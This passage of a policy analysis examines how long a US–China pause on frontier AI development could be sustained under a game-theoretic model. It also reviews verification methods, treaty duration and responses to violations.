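Each country must also prefer the monitored pause to an open race. Before accounting for monitoring, the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than the race. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Cooperation is therefore possible only while each country's loss from enough monitoring to deter cheating is no larger than its gain from the pause. Here that requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

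| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed a month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

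Deterrence at the minimum level of monitoring is weak protection, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either would pay for. Gan's condition is enough to deter a government that weighs its chances as he assumes, but not a reckless one.

How long the pause can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. The length also depends on how quickly the leader could restart its programme. Cooperation would end in month 14.8 if restarting took a month, and in month 10.9 if it took two. Gan also considers a pause in which both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it, which makes cooperation more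 valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

### Why narrowing the chip lead shortens the pause

A follower with as much compute as the leader would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, or about 0.087 findings a month. Neither country would pay for that at the baseline price, but a pause could begin if monitoring cost half as much. Gan's calculation for the equal-compute case excludes diffusion, so a follower that also learned from the leader would catch up even faster.

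If a deal trades American chips for access to Chinese data centres, the chips would shorten the time Washington has to act on what its inspectors find. The United States cannot give up much of its lead in compute and still count on its lead in models to provide a long warning.

The 18.9-month figure may already be too high for the United States and China. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research moves only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China had about a fifth of American compute in April 2025, which would give it about 45% of the American pace under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. In the closest case he calculates, a follower with 42% of the leader's pace catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation ends in month 2.5. The comparison is rough because neither country uses all its compute for frontier research.

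Slowing diffusion would delay the follower's catch-up more than slowing chip growth would. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Better security at American laboratories and limits on distillation may therefore help a pause more than tighter chip controls would. A mutual freeze on installing new AI chips would go further. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze would hold it steady. But the freeze would also stop both countries from expanding ordinary AI services.

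If the follower caught up in models as well, a country that cheated by secretly advancing would take the lead immediately. A pause could then hold only if a small lead gave little advantage. Gan finds that two equal countries could cooperate until month 12.4 if a cheating country needed 12 months' worth of progress to gain a decisive advantage, but could never begin cooperating if six months' worth was enough.

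Other models also find that the stability of an agreement depends heavily on the value of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage and when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Certainty makes the follower desperate and the leader overconfident. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) values winning a race at 1.5 times a continued agreement and puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 10%. Cooperation then holds as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning, because at 74% the expected value of cheating (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74) is about 1, the value of the agreement. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit drops to 56%.

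Inspections would also show each side how strong the other is, which is not always reassuring. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states that can gain speed by giving up safety. In the model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but learning that they are close can increase the danger. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. A public count of chips could therefore reassure both governments while one is far ahead, then alarm them if the gap narrows.

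### What the numbers leave out

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and says that there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control. Small changes to the payoffs can have large effects. If the leader expected to win 60% of control in an open race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from pausing, and cooperation would end in month 2.9.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. Fear of catastrophe gives countries a reason to sign an agreement, but too much fear weakens the threat that enforces it. In the main example, a country whose rival cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it restarts. But the AI Futures Project's scenario is much more dangerous than those payoffs imply, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The leader would rather lose its position than restart,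 and the follower knows it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less dangerous, so cooperation becomes possible only from month 6.1, and it ends in month 10.4.

A further assumption is that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious loss. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI better than top human experts first, in month 39.6. The follower stops benefiting from diffusion once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example in cyber operations.

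Gan also models cheating by the leader less carefully, fixing the follower's response window at 12 months. If that window shrank as American compute grew, cooperation could end in month 12.4 rather than 18.9.

The model's monitoring costs include staff and equipment but not the possible loss of secrets to inspectors, which negotiators in earlier arms control talks found hard to prevent. A government that feared exposing its data centres to sabotage would count the cost of monitoring as higher, and doubling that cost in the model would prevent the pause from starting.

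### What a second layer would change

A single capability score also leaves out the areas where the follower is ahead. China's strengths in manufacturing and minerals could affect a pause in at least three ways.

In Gan's model, the share of control each country would have if the pause collapsed into a race also determines what it gets from cooperating. A larger share would therefore give China, the follower, more to lose by cheating. If China's share rose from 50% to 55%, cooperation would last until month 25.7.

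China could also punish an American breakout by withholding rare earths, even if it hadn't caught up in models. Suppose this cut the American payoff from cheating from 3.2 to 2.8. In Gan's formula, the American temptation would fall from 0.383 to ln(1.8/1.5), or 0.182, and China would need a response window of only 3.3 months instead of 6.9. In the version where China's window shrinks over time, this would delay the end of cooperation from month 12.4 to month 18.9. The delay would be no longer than that because withholding rare earths wouldn't discourage China itself from cheating. Only American leverage over China, such as control of chipmaking equipment, could do that.

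The third effect works against the pause. A country with large drone and robot factories might turn a short lead in models into military power faster than a country without them. If that raised China's payoff from cheating to 3.6, the United States would need a window of 9.9 months, and cooperation would end in about month seven.

The two stabilising effects seem more likely to dominate during a pause of a year or two. China can halt mineral shipments within days, and new mines will take years to weaken that threat. A lead of a few months would probably end before the leading country could redesign weapons around its better model, produce them and train troops, although it could install new software on existing drones overnight.

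### What verification can establish

Nobody has measured what a finding would cost, because no complete system for monitoring a pause exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides monitoring into three tasks: tracking new chips, watching known data centres and finding unknown ones.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
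| Chip counts | How many chips exist and who has them | Does not show what they compute | Feasible for new chips with access to factories; incomplete for old ones |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Whether a site is running and, with more access, what it runs | Misses undeclared sites | Inspectors could start soon; detailed checks need development |
| Hardware guarantees | What a chip has done, or that it cannot do forbidden work | Fails if someone compromises the chip | No jointly trusted design yet |
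| Checks on research | Whether known laboratories follow the rules | Small secret teams leave few traces | Interviews and whistleblower channels are ready; automated checks are not |

Counting new chips is the most promising task because few companies make the essential parts. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, since China is building its own supply chain. Existing chips are harder to count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

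At a declared data centre, inspectors can watch the equipment, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. The simplest and most reliable check is to confirm that a site has no power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, even if the two governments have no processor they both trust. The record would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether the owner had described the work truthfully and whether the rules allowed it.

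More automated checks are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools that do not yet meet the necessary standard, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

Aarne and Petrie want to add a secure processor to each AI chip that could report what the chip had done or block work the agreement forbids. Each government would suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. The two governments could design the processor together, or fit two, one from each side, and lock the chip whenever their outputs differed. International staff would also have to oversee production and test samples. Testing one chip in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Beijing already steers its companies towards Chinese processors, so it would probably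 insist on a secure processor of its own.

Such processors could enforce the rules or only report on compliance. If they only report, countries can still use the chips for anything, so a race could start suddenly if the agreement collapsed. If they enforce the rules, a country that finds a way around them gains a larger advantage, because its rival's chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie suggest having the rules expire unless the parties renew them, which would keep every chip up to date. But a government could then threaten to shut down its rival's chips by refusing to renew.

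Limits on chips are not enough if algorithms keep improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. Its draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training.

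*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions. Governments could quickly set up whistleblower channels, interview researchers, use ordinary intelligence methods and require several employees of each laboratory to sign statements of compliance. These methods are practical while frontier research depends on perhaps tens of thousands of people. They will weaken as AI systems take over the research, because fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Small experiments are also hard to notice. One study Scher cites found that about half the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop.

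Undeclared data centres are the hardest problem, according to both Scher and Koopmanschap and Barten. Public methods can find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much less reliable below that size, and larger sites could escape it through deliberate concealment. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

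A higher limit on the size of training runs is much easier to enforce, but it permits more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit, but a hidden site with 10,000 would need little more than a day. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ calculations, which would take the same site more than three years.

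### When an agreement should end or change

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no end date. Governments might lift its limits once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. A country that is behind could see this as a promise to stay behind indefinitely, since the leader could always argue that the science was not ready.

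Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes conditions for relaxing the limits from conditions for ending the agreement. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed defines when its purpose has been achieved, and most only explain how a member may leave. Progress in safety would be the most accurate condition for relaxing the limits, but governments would argue about whether it had occurred. A fixed date leaves no room for argument, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race.

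Finke's compromise is a five-year agreement. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This is easier for a follower to accept than a treaty with no end date, and the two governments don't have to settle a scientific question before they sign.

Reviews need to be much more frequent than either proposal suggests. Scher and colleagues would hold the first review conference after three years, but in Gan's main example, cooperation would have stopped being worthwhile about 17 months before that. A review every six months would fit his figures better, because the response window shrinks by less than two months between reviews. Each review should estimate how long the follower would need to catch up using its compute, research and what it learns from the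 leader, instead of just comparing the two countries' best models.

Short terms could also reduce the temptation to cheat. A follower that needs nine months to catch up gains little from cheating if the leader will restart in six. But if the governments renewed the pause automatically, a secret project could continue from one term to the next, so every renewal would need a new round of inspections.

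Proposals differ on how much warning a departing member should give. Finke recommends four months, the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues want 12 months and would require the departing state to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that. A state that expected to lose its chips by leaving openly would also have a reason to cheat in secret. A shorter notice period with inspections until the last day would be more realistic.

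### How to respond to a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after inspectors find a violation, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out a procedure. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If doubts remain, an Executive Council can order an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. The Council can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the state to give up hardware.

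These deadlines are short compared with a response window of several months. The Council is the weak point. It would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A better rule would give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse.

If an inspection were blocked, the accusing state's remaining options would be more dangerous. The draft lets a state with credible evidence act alone as a last resort, and lists sabotage and military strikes among the possible measures. Other members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a nuclear power would be unlikely to keep that promise if its own data centre had just been bombed.

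Restarting AI development is a more believable response between the two leading powers, and the one Gan assumes. But it brings back the race the agreement was meant to stop, so it is too severe a response to a late report or a slightly oversized training run. Before signing, the two governments could agree on milder responses, such as extra inspections, a halt to chip deliveries and a limited restart that ends when the violation does. Waiting for rivals to stop first would be harmful. *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 model of competing AI firms, finds that when disaster is likely, each firm wants to stop only if the others do, and that poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition.

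Both governments would also need staff, chips and plans ready for a restart, since each month of delay shortens the pause by about four months in Gan's main example. Those preparations would look much like preparations to cheat, so the agreement should specify how large a reserve each side may keep and let inspectors visit it.
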